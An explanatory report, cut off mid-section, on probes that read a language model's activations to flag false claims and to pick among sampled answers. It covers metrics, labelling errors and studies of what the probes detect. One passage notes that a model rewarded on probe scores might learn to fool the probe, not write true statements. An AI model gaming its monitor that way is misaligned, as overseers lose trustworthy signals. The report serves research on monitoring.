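# Probes on a language model's activations as test-time monitors, and what they gain from extra samples

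## Activations, probes and sampling: the background

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally to estimate some property of the text, such as whether a statement is false. Language models often write false statements as fluently as true ones, and checking every statement against outside sources takes time and money. A probe needs little extra computation because it can reuse numbers the model has already computed. Developers can use its score to flag doubtful claims while the model answers. They can also have the model answer the same question several times and use the score to choose which answer to return. The extra computation at answer time may then improve the results, which researchers call test-time scaling.

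### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the computation starts again on the longer text. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 such rounds. Because the draw is random, the same question asked again usually produces a different answer. (If the software always takes the likeliest token instead, repeated runs give essentially the same text, and there is nothing to choose between.)

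The activations arise on the way from the text to those probabilities. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture. A transformer is a stack of layers. It holds a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers, at each token position, and each layer adds two updates to that vector:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

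The attention update brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward update transforms the vector at its own position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the full arithmetic. These vectors are the activations, also known as hidden states. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, which makes about 100,000 numbers per token.

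A language model can make errors because it writes one token at a time. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the". Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, so "smallest" is a likely next word, but few true endings remain after it. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 finished the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is wrong. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that the activations should still carry information about the falsehood, because that information helps predict what comes next. Text that has just stated a misconception often goes on to correct it.

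### The linear probe

The simplest probe computes

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

In the probe formula sigmoid(w·h + b), h is the activation vector from one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its matching weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (0.5, −1, 2), w = (1, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.6, the weighted sum is 1.6, adding b gives 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.73. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* to give every token a probability of belonging to a hallucination, meaning a specific claim that the facts do not support.

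To fit the probe, a developer collects texts, labels each claim as false (y = 1) or true (y = 0), runs the language model over them and saves the activations. An optimiser then looks for the w and b that minimise

average of −[y log(score) + (1 − y) log(1 − score)] + α‖w‖²

The bracketed expression is large for confident mistakes. A false claim that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. The last term penalises large weights, and α sets how strongly. This is ordinary logistic regression, in the form that *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses for its probes. Fitting changes only w and b, while the language model stays frozen and supplies h for each example.

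The penalty on large weights helps keep a probe from memorising its training examples, which it can easily do when each activation vector has several thousand numbers. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) fitted probes on 15,090 labelled answers. At first, the probes' AUROC (explained below) was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on those answers than on new ones. Restricting each probe to 512 directions in the activations cut the difference to about 0.01. Fitting took under an hour per model, and the finished probe needs less than half a millisecond per answer. Unusually, the activations come from a separate "observer" model that reads the finished answer. The method therefore works even on answers from models whose internals are closed, but it requires running the observer.

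Developers also have to choose which layer and which tokens to read. Obeso and colleagues score every token, using a layer near the top of the model. Rathmayr and colleagues average a middle layer's activations over the whole answer. Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *SCATR*, take only the answer's last token, from the next-to-last layer, and feed its activations to a small neural network instead of a linear formula. Rathmayr and colleagues prefer a linear probe because it can recover only what the activations already encode in a simple form, whereas a larger classifier might compute the answer itself. That objection probably matters more to someone studying the model than to someone who only wants accurate flags.

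### Threshold, precision, recall, AUROC and calibration

Suppose a model writes a short biography of Ada Merrow, an invented chemist, and a probe scores ten of its claims. A high score means "probably false".

| Claim about Merrow | Probe score | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Won a national medal in 1938 | 0.95 | false |
| Wrote a paper called "On Slow Crystals" | 0.90 | false |
| Studied under Otto Brandt | 0.80 | true |
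| Moved to Leeds in 1927 | 0.70 | false |
| Was born on 3 March 1899 | 0.60 | true |
| Had two brothers | 0.40 | false |
| Ran a dye laboratory | 0.30 | true |
| Published in German | 0.20 | true |
| Held a doctorate | 0.10 | true |
| Worked as a chemist | 0.05 | true |

A monitor needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a claim. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags five claims, three of which are false. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 3/5 or 60%. Its recall, the share of false claims that it catches, is 3/4 or 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 increases precision to 100% but reduces recall to 50%. Lowering it to 0.25 catches every false claim, but three of the seven flags are wrong. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed false claim is compared with a false alarm.

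AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank claims, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table has four false and six true claims, which makes 24 pairs. The false claim scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes reached 0.879 to 0.894 on real answers.

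In a calibrated probe, about 70% of the claims that score around 0.7 are false. The five lowest scores in the table average 0.21, and 20% of those claims are false, which is a good match. The five highest average 0.79, but only 60% of those claims are false, so the probe is overconfident there. Ten claims are far too few to judge calibration in practice. A probe can rank claims well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.875, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would then never flag a claim.

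Precision also depends on how common false claims are. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe in the table catches 75% of false claims and wrongly flags a third of true ones. If only ten of 100 claims are false, it will raise about 37 flags, and about 30 of them will be wrong. Rathmayr and colleagues ran into this problem with their largest probe. Its F1 score (a single number combining precision and recall) was 0.76 on their whole test set, where 35% of answers contained unsupported content. On answers from two models whose rates were near 10%, F1 fell to about 0.40 at the same threshold.

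### Choosing among several answers

Now someone asks in which year Merrow left the laboratory. The right answer is 1934, and five samples from the model come out like this:

| Sample | Answer | Probe score (chance of being false) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1936 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1934 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1936 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1931 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1936 | 0.50 |

Majority vote returns the most common answer, 1936, which is wrong. Best-of-N, here with N = 5, returns the candidate that a verifier rates best. A verifier is anything that scores candidates, such as a probe, a test or another language model. This probe estimates falsehood, so best-of-N picks the candidate with the lowest score and returns 1934, which is correct. It would have failed if sample 5 had scored 0.25. Shyamal and colleagues also combine the two methods by weighting each sample's vote by its estimated chance of being correct. Here 1936 gets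 1.35 votes and 1934 gets 0.70, so the weighted vote is also wrong.

Coverage, or pass@N, is the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. No selector can beat it, because a selector cannot return an answer that the model never produced. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives coverage as 1 − (1 − p)^N when each sample is independently correct with probability p. With p = 0.2, coverage is 67% for five samples and 99% for twenty. Researchers usually estimate coverage for k samples from a larger pool, as 1 minus the fraction of k-sample subsets that contain no correct answer. For the five answers above, one of which is correct, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate for k = 2 is 40%.

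Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, can rise much faster than the accuracy of the answers selected. On a benchmark of real software bugs, where unit tests check each attempt, an open model went from solving 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt to 56% with 250. On competition-style mathematics problems, which had no such checker, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of voting, or of picking with a reward model (a language model trained to score answers), rose by less than one percentage point, to about 41%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that coverage needs the right answer to appear only once, while voting needs it to be the model's most common answer, and more samples only make it more certain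 which answer is most common.

Voting is hard to improve on when the model is usually right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares it with a trained verifier, using 32 samples per problem. Where most of the samples were correct, voting picked a correct answer at least 99% of the time on both an arithmetic puzzle and a set of school mathematics problems. The verifier was more useful on the other problems, and over all the puzzles that had both right and wrong samples, it cut the error rate from 24.7% to 3.1%. A selector is therefore best judged by how much of the gap between majority vote and coverage it closes, and *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that fraction. Voting also requires answers that can match. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, and neither do two correct biographies,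 so a verifier is useful for such tasks.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sampling complete answers in parallel from two other uses of extra compute, extending a single line of reasoning and searching over partial answers. A probe can be used with any of the three, though most of the evidence on selection comes from parallel samples.

### Early history

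The idea that a model's own computation might reveal its errors developed in 2022 and 2023. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked Anthropic's models whether their own proposed answers were true and recorded the probability of the reply "True". They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. That predictor reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia but only 0.606 on a word-prediction task it had not trained on. It was not a probe in the sense used here, because its training altered the whole model. Azaria and Mitchell, without changing the model, fitted a classifier to activations from true and false sentences on five topics and tested it on a sixth. Its accuracy averaged 71% for one model and 83% for another. The classifier was a small network with three hidden layers, although Roy and colleagues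 describe it as linear. On sentences the model had written, its accuracy was at most 64% with a threshold of 0.5, and 71% after Azaria and Mitchell tuned the threshold. They suggested that a chatbot could mark a statement classified as false, or delete it and write another.

### Three jobs for one score

A probe's score can serve as a monitor, a selector or a reward. A monitor raises a flag when the score crosses a threshold. Precision and recall measure how useful the flags are, and calibration helps in setting the threshold. A selector uses the scores to compare candidate answers to the same question. It depends on how well the probe ranks the candidates within each question, measured by within-problem AUROC, and hardly at all on calibration or on the probe's ability to tell hard questions from easy ones. When the score is a reward, training adjusts the language model's weights to make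 outputs with good scores more likely. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes in all three ways in a single system.

This report is about using probes for monitoring and selection, and it covers reward training only where that affects these uses. A model rewarded for good probe scores might learn to write true statements, or it might only learn to produce activations that the probe scores well. In the second case, the probe would be a poor monitor and selector from then on.

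## How a probe flags false claims while the model is writing

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so a single verdict on the whole answer does not help its reader much. Obeso and colleagues built a monitor that instead flags particular words as the model writes, and they published their data and an audit of its errors.

The probe checks entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations. Each entity occupies a specific run of tokens, called a span, so the probe can score it as soon as the model has written it. Checking whole claims is slower because the system has to wait for the sentence to end and then have another model restate the claim. The restated claim also no longer lines up with the original tokens.

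### Collecting and labelling long answers

The probe needs training text with many true and many false details. Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, but found that many of the answers were vague. They therefore wrote LongFact++, which is about ten times as large. For most of it, a language model wrote 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. The rest are prompts for 500 biographies, about 1,000 research summaries with references, and the facts behind 500 landmark US court cases. They avoided obscure cases because the models often refused to discuss them, and a refusal contains nothing to label. Every prompt also includes a request for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible. This pushes the model to give details where it might otherwise stay vague, so errors are probably more common than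 in everyday use.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then read each answer, copied out the checkable spans and searched the web for evidence. It labelled each span "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information", and Obeso and colleagues treated the last two labels as hallucinations. A real entity still counted as an error if it was wrong in context, for instance a university that the person described never attended. The labelling model occasionally invented a span that was not in the answer, so they discarded any span that did not match the text word for word.

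Half of the spans in a sample of these answers had five tokens or fewer, and 90% had at most 13. The longer ones often state a false relationship between real entities, such as a claim that the Senate never ratified something because a particular senator opposed it. No single name in such a claim is wrong, so the labelling model marks the whole phrase.

The two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, each supplied 8,000 long answers. Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B supplied 2,000 each. Labelling each answer took 45 seconds and cost about $0.70, or roughly $15,000 for all 22,000. The two Llama models also supplied another 3,000 short answers to trivia questions. The probes for the Llama models trained on all 25,000 answers, while those for the other three models each trained only on that model's own 2,000.

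### Fitting the probe to tokens and spans

Tokens inside a hallucinated span are labelled 1, and all others are labelled 0. Because most tokens lie outside these spans, those inside get ten times the weight in the loss, which training minimises.

Labelling every token in a false span creates a problem. If a model wrongly writes "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the last token, "02". A token-by-token loss would still penalise the probe for giving "born" a low score. Obeso and colleagues therefore added a second loss that depends only on m, the highest token score in the span:

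span loss = −log(m) if the span is false, and −log(1 − m) if it is true

Suppose the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the span is false, the token-by-token loss averages 1.58, even though the probe has detected the error. The span loss is 0.11 because it uses only the highest score. If the span is true, the span loss is 2.3, because one high score is enough to cause a false alarm. Training starts with the token loss, which gives steadier guidance early on, and gradually shifts to the span loss.

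The software uses the probe to score each token as the model writes it. It can highlight any token that scores above the threshold without knowing where a span begins or ends. In the tests, where the spans are known, each span's score is the highest score among its tokens.

### What the adapters change

A stronger version of the detector adds low-rank adapters (LoRA) to the language model. An adapter leaves a layer's original weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two much smaller trainable matrices, B and A, so for an input h the layer computes Wh + BAh instead of Wh. Obeso and colleagues put adapters in all the layers below the probe and trained them together with the probe, so that these layers produce activations from which false claims are easier to detect. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a probe, because the adapters change the model and may change the text it writes.

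The adapters damaged the 8B model considerably when nothing limited how far they could change its outputs. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, chose the adapted model's answers over the original's only 35.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalising the KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, prevented this damage. When the penalty had the same weight as the probe's own loss, the judge chose the adapted model's answers 52.8% of the time and MMLU accuracy was 71.2%. The detector's AUROC on long answers fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.890.

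The main results in the next table come from a different, weaker restraint, under which the adapted 8B model won only 34.4% of comparisons. The 0.890 is the relevant figure for using the detector inside the model that writes the answers. The original model could instead write the answers while the adapted copy only reads them, but that requires running a second model.

The adapters also made lightly restrained models more cautious in a few examples, although nobody had trained for this effect. One model cited studies on collagen for arthritis and then wrote in its reference list that it could not find them. Obeso and colleagues present these examples as anecdotes.

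### Comparison with uncertainty measures

A developer could also look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output, which requires no labelled data. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures disagreement about meaning. The system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

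semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of samples in group c. Suppose ten samples say when the invented chemist Ada Merrow left her laboratory. If six say 1934, three say 1936 and one says 1931, the semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

To apply this to long answers, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each span and sampled ten continuations. They used GPT-4.1 to check which continuations implied each other, and treated those as equivalent. The table gives the AUROC for each method, with Llama-3.1-8B first and Llama-3.3-70B second.

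| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.742 / 0.712 | 0.719 / 0.714 | 0.854 / 0.867 | 0.894 / 0.905 |
| HealthBench (medical) | 0.665 / 0.647 | 0.654 / 0.604 | 0.856 / 0.873 | 0.896 / 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.938 / 0.842 | 0.910 / 0.810 | 0.918 / 0.948 | 0.965 / 0.983 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.782 / 0.689 | 0.852 / 0.793 | 0.845 / 0.864 | 0.885 / 0.875 |

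On long answers, the probes far outperform the other methods, even on medical prompts, which were not in their training data. Results on LongFact were similar for the other three models, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 for linear probes and 0.87 to 0.89 with adapters. The mathematics result is more surprising, since the probes were trained only on factual answers. Mathematical solutions have no entities to check, so each solution was given the score of its highest-scoring token.

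The uncertainty measures are probably weak on long answers partly because a biography can continue in many true ways. Ten continuations might mention ten different facts, all correct, and still produce a high semantic entropy. The method also takes a lot of computation. Prasad and colleagues counted about 65 checkable entities per answer when another model, Gemma-3-12B, answered LongFact++ prompts. Covering one such answer would take 650 continuations and nearly 3,000 pairwise comparisons.

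The linear probe has less of an advantage on short answers. For the 8B model, token entropy outperformed the probe on trivia, and semantic entropy did slightly better than the probe in mathematics. Obeso and colleagues also made the trivia test easier by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none, which removed the doubtful cases.

Roy and colleagues kept those cases in and found that a simple confidence score, based on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, beat linear probes on TriviaQA in all five of their models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe. They trained their probes on only 500 questions and used activations from only the first five positions of each response, so they did not test the best possible probe. Still, for short answers from models of this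 size, it makes sense to try the token probabilities first.

Asking the model whether it has made a mistake also works better on short answers than on long ones. Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether particular sentences they had written contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia and 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models for this task helped only a little.

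Labelling long answers is also hard to avoid. Probes trained only on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, while those trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on trivia. The same labels can serve more than one model, since detectors trained on one model usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 of their normal AUROC when applied to another model's answers.

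### Moving the threshold

Even with an AUROC of 0.9, a detector misses many errors at any practical threshold. Obeso and colleagues compare methods at thresholds where each wrongly flags 10% of supported spans. On LongFact answers from the 70B model, the probe with adapters catches 72% of hallucinated spans, the linear probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%. In an answer with 60 spans, 15 of them false, the probe with adapters would catch about 11 and raise four or five false alarms, so around 70% of its flags would be right.

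A monitor can also favour precision more heavily. At a threshold of 0.7, Prasad and colleagues' monitor had 85% precision in use but caught only 56% of hallucinations. It is a different probe on a different model, so the two results are not on the same precision-recall curve.

Obeso and colleagues also used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers, to test having the model abstain after a flag. As soon as any token scored above 0.5, the software stopped the answer and returned a reply such as "I don't know". The monitor reduced the share of questions the 70B model attempted from 76.1% to 19.1%, and raised its accuracy on attempted questions from 27.9% to 50.4%.

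Per 1,000 questions, that means:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the monitor | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The monitor removed 454 wrong answers (83%) and 116 right ones (55%). This trade-off is worthwhile wherever a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, but Obeso and colleagues consider it impractical for real use, where people expect a system to be helpful as well as accurate. The other four models followed the same pattern. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 9.1% to 23.2%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 59.8% to 9.2%.

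### Reading a whole span or claim

Taking the highest token score works well when one token gives the error away. It is less suited to a false relationship between two real people, where the evidence may be spread over both names. An attention probe can combine evidence from several tokens. It computes

weight of token i = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

score = sigmoid(w·Σᵢ(weightᵢ × vᵢ) + b)

Here learned matrices compute the vectors kᵢ and vᵢ from token i's activations, and q is a learned vector that determines which tokens get more weight. The weights add up to 1. In "born in 2002", the probe could put nearly all the weight on the last token, and for a false relationship it could divide the weight between the names. The probe has to wait for the end of the span, and it also needs to be told where the span begins and ends, which Prasad and colleagues do with a separate probe.

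There is good evidence that combining information from different tokens helps when the text is long. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) tested probes on LongFact++ answers with a median length of about 740 tokens. They counted an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked entities lacked support. For the 8B Llama model, probes that read a fixed position reached an AUROC of at most 0.65. Scoring each token separately and averaging the top 10% reached 0.71. A small network did best, at 0.78. It computes 256 features for each token, keeps the highest value of each feature across the answer, and scores the combination, so it can use features from different tokens together. It added about 0.01 seconds to the 0.4 seconds a short answer took.

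Fujikawa and Sato did not test an attention probe on these answers. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) compared attention probes with linear ones for predicting a hallucination before the model starts to answer. The attention probes' AUROC was up to 0.23 higher, but the gain varied a lot, ranging on one dataset from 0.02 for Llama-2-7B to 0.17 for Qwen2.5-3B. A typical entity span of five tokens gives an attention probe much less to combine, so the benefit there may be smaller.

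A probe can also score whole claims. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) train a probe that reads the model's activations and gives each claim one score. They report results comparable to methods that sample many answers, but their probe needs only one answer and therefore far less computation. A claim-level score also suits claims that state a false relationship between real entities. But as *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) points out, a single score per claim cannot be mapped onto individual tokens. Readers can use the score to see which claim to doubt, but it is less useful for stopping the model mid-sentence.

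### Errors in the labels

All the long-answer results from Obeso and colleagues measure agreement with the labelling model, which makes mistakes. A person who independently labelled 50 spans agreed with the model on 84% of them. Obeso and colleagues also inserted 904 factual errors into passages based on Wikipedia. The labelling model found 80.6% of the errors, but it also marked as hallucinations 15.8% of the unchanged entities it extracted.

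The missed errors affect the recall figures. In the Wikipedia test, the labelling model missed errors only by failing to pick them out as spans, and it correctly labelled every error it did pick out. In real answers, the errors it fails to pick out are left out of the test, so the probe's recall is measured only on the rest. At the Wikipedia test's miss rate, the 72% reported above would fall to about 58% if the probe caught none of the missed errors, and would stay at 72% if it caught them as often as the others.

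True claims labelled as hallucinations affect precision. If the probe flags one, the test counts a correct detection instead of a false alarm, and if the probe doesn't flag it, the test counts a miss. Counting "insufficient information" as a hallucination probably adds to the problem, since true facts can be hard to find on the web. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar bias in question-answering tests, where labelling methods that require strict agreement with a reference text mostly err by labelling correct answers as hallucinations.

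The effect on AUROC depends on whether the errors are random. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the average effect of random errors on a test set with equal numbers of true and false cases:

expected change in AUROC ≈ (share of wrong labels) × |2A − 1|

where A is the true AUROC. Random errors pull the measured value towards 0.5. If 16% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect detector, with A = 1, would measure only 0.84. Yet the probes score between 0.85 and 0.91 on the long answers in the table. One explanation is that fewer than 16% of the labels are wrong. A sample of 50 is small, and the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. The other is that the probe has learned some of the labelling model's mistakes, for example by scoring obscure but true claims as false. In that case, the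 measured AUROC could be too high.

Other detectors provide some evidence for this second possibility. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that detectors based on language models look better than they are when language models also supply the test labels, whereas random label errors make detectors look worse. When Obeso and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 answers, the AUROC rose by about 0.01. This small change suggests that careless labelling errors had little effect, but both labelling models come from Anthropic and may make the same systematic errors. Labelling each entity twice and keeping only the labels that agree, as Prasad and colleagues do, has the same limitation if the same model labels both times.

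Shared mistakes would also favour the probe over semantic entropy, because only the probe was trained on the labelling model's judgements. The trivia and mathematics tests are a useful check, since grading a single final answer is much easier than checking dozens of claims on the web. The 70B model's linear probe still beat semantic entropy on both, by 0.14 and 0.07, but for the 8B model the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. The probe's lead of 0.13 to 0.27 on long answers may therefore come partly from the labels, especially for the smaller model.

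## What the probe's score measures, and where it misleads

Even with perfect labels, a probe could separate true claims from false ones without detecting truth, because training can pick up any pattern in the activations that correlates with the labels. The probe could track truth (whether the claim matches the facts), knowledge (whether the model is recalling something it learned in training or filling a gap with something plausible), or resemblance to the errors in the probe's training set, for instance because the text is about an obscure person.

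Truth, knowledge and resemblance are usually correlated, because models make most of their errors where they lack knowledge, and they lack knowledge mostly about obscure subjects. The table shows cases where the three differ, with the score a probe would give if it tracked only one of them. A high score again means "probably false".

| Case | Example | Truth | Knowledge | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
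| Confident false belief | "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" | high | low | low, if the training errors concern obscure people |
| True guess | A lucky answer about where a little-known person was born | low | high | high |
| Common misconception | "People use only 10% of their brains" | high | low | high only if the training set has similar misconceptions |
| Requested fiction | The birthplace of a character the user asked for | no right score | high | high |

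### Where the signal sits, and how far it carries

Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, fitted probes to Mistral and Llama models on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews. The probes worked best on the tokens that make the answer right or wrong, such as those of "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, a city on a river". They did worse on the last token of the whole response. This fits the approach of Obeso and colleagues, who score every token and keep the highest score in a span.

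The probes transferred poorly from one dataset to another. Many still scored above 0.5 on a new dataset, but simple scores based on the output probabilities usually did about as well there. The clearest exceptions were pairs of datasets that need the same skill, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that a model has several encodings of truthfulness, each tied to a skill, rather than a universal one. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found something similar in five other models. For each of three benchmarks, they took the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers. The resulting directions were mostly nearly perpendicular to each other.

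Poor transfer is evidence against the idea that these probes track truth in general. Models may represent correctness differently for each skill, or each probe may have learned the peculiarities of its own dataset. But the probes of Obeso and colleagues, which were trained only on factual answers, still did well on mathematics, perhaps because their training text was much more varied.

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. The probe could add little where nearly all the samples were right, and it helped most where the model was usually wrong but sometimes right. It beat majority vote on these questions, but majority vote is bound to fail on many of them, and even a random pick will sometimes do better. A random pick is therefore the fairer comparison, and the probe beat that too. They argued from this that a model may encode the right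 answer and still consistently write a wrong one.

### Comparing the probe with cheaper signals

A probe can also score well by picking up information that is available without reading the activations. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with classifiers that use only the question's wording, length, topic and any year it mentions. The probes read the activations just before the answer starts. On 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, a difference within the noise.

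The results for Llama 3.2 3B were very different. On two standard trivia sets, its probe beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points, and it kept most of that advantage on question sets it had not been trained on. Kazei points out that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it tended to answer wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Whatever the cause, a probe's good result on one model is weak evidence that a probe will work well on another.

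The model's confidence in its own output explains much of the rest of the probe's signal. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for this confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much activations add to a detector that already combines several output signals. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, it raised AUROC by at most 0.004. The identity of the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen on that task, so a probe could score highly just by learning which identifiers tend to be fake.

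The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues report that their direction beats the model's answer probabilities by up to 32 points on factual multiple-choice questions. Another version of the same paper, titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, finds that the direction does worse than the best available output-based score on knowledge benchmarks and does better only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

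These comparisons matter less for selection than for monitoring. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, activations add little to predictions across questions once the baseline includes question difficulty, but they can still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A selector only compares answers to the same question, so controlling for difficulty does not weaken it.

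### Knowledge that the output does not show

The best evidence that models "know more than they show" also comes from comparing answers within a question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, point out that recognising one answer as wrong does not require knowing the right one. They therefore define a model's knowledge of a fact, under a given scoring method, as

K = share of (right answer, wrong answer) pairs in which the right answer scores higher

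K is close to the within-problem AUROC. Knowledge is "hidden" if a score that uses activations has a statistically significantly higher average K than every score that uses only output probabilities.

The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model wrote 1,000 answers per question, and a judge model graded them. The output-based scores were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

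One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. There were two right and four wrong candidate answers, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Answer probability ranked three of the pairs correctly, the "True" method five, and the linear probe all eight.

The probe's average K was higher than that of the best output-based score for all three models, by 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The gain in accuracy was much smaller:

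| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step, one answer | 21.2% |
| Majority vote over 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Highest answer probability | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score for correctness | 23.7% |
| Perfect selector (coverage) | 44.3% |

The probe closed only about 8% of the gap between majority vote and coverage. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the right answers it missed were guesses. With 1,000 attempts, a model will sometimes name the right record label by luck, and in these "true guess" cases there is no knowledge for the probe to detect. The probe seems to detect knowledge partly by design, since its training examples came mostly from questions the model could answer.

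Gekhman and colleagues found that in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. They had added that answer to the list from a database, so the probe's score may partly reflect how databases word their entries. Still, the result suggests that the model knows some answers that sampling cannot produce.

### Recall can look the same when the answer is false

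Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, dispute that activations encode truth at all. They argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, and a model can use that association to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there.

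To test this, they had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete about 12,300 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. A large change means the answer depended on the subject. They called an error "associated" if the change was greater than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

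They then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC.

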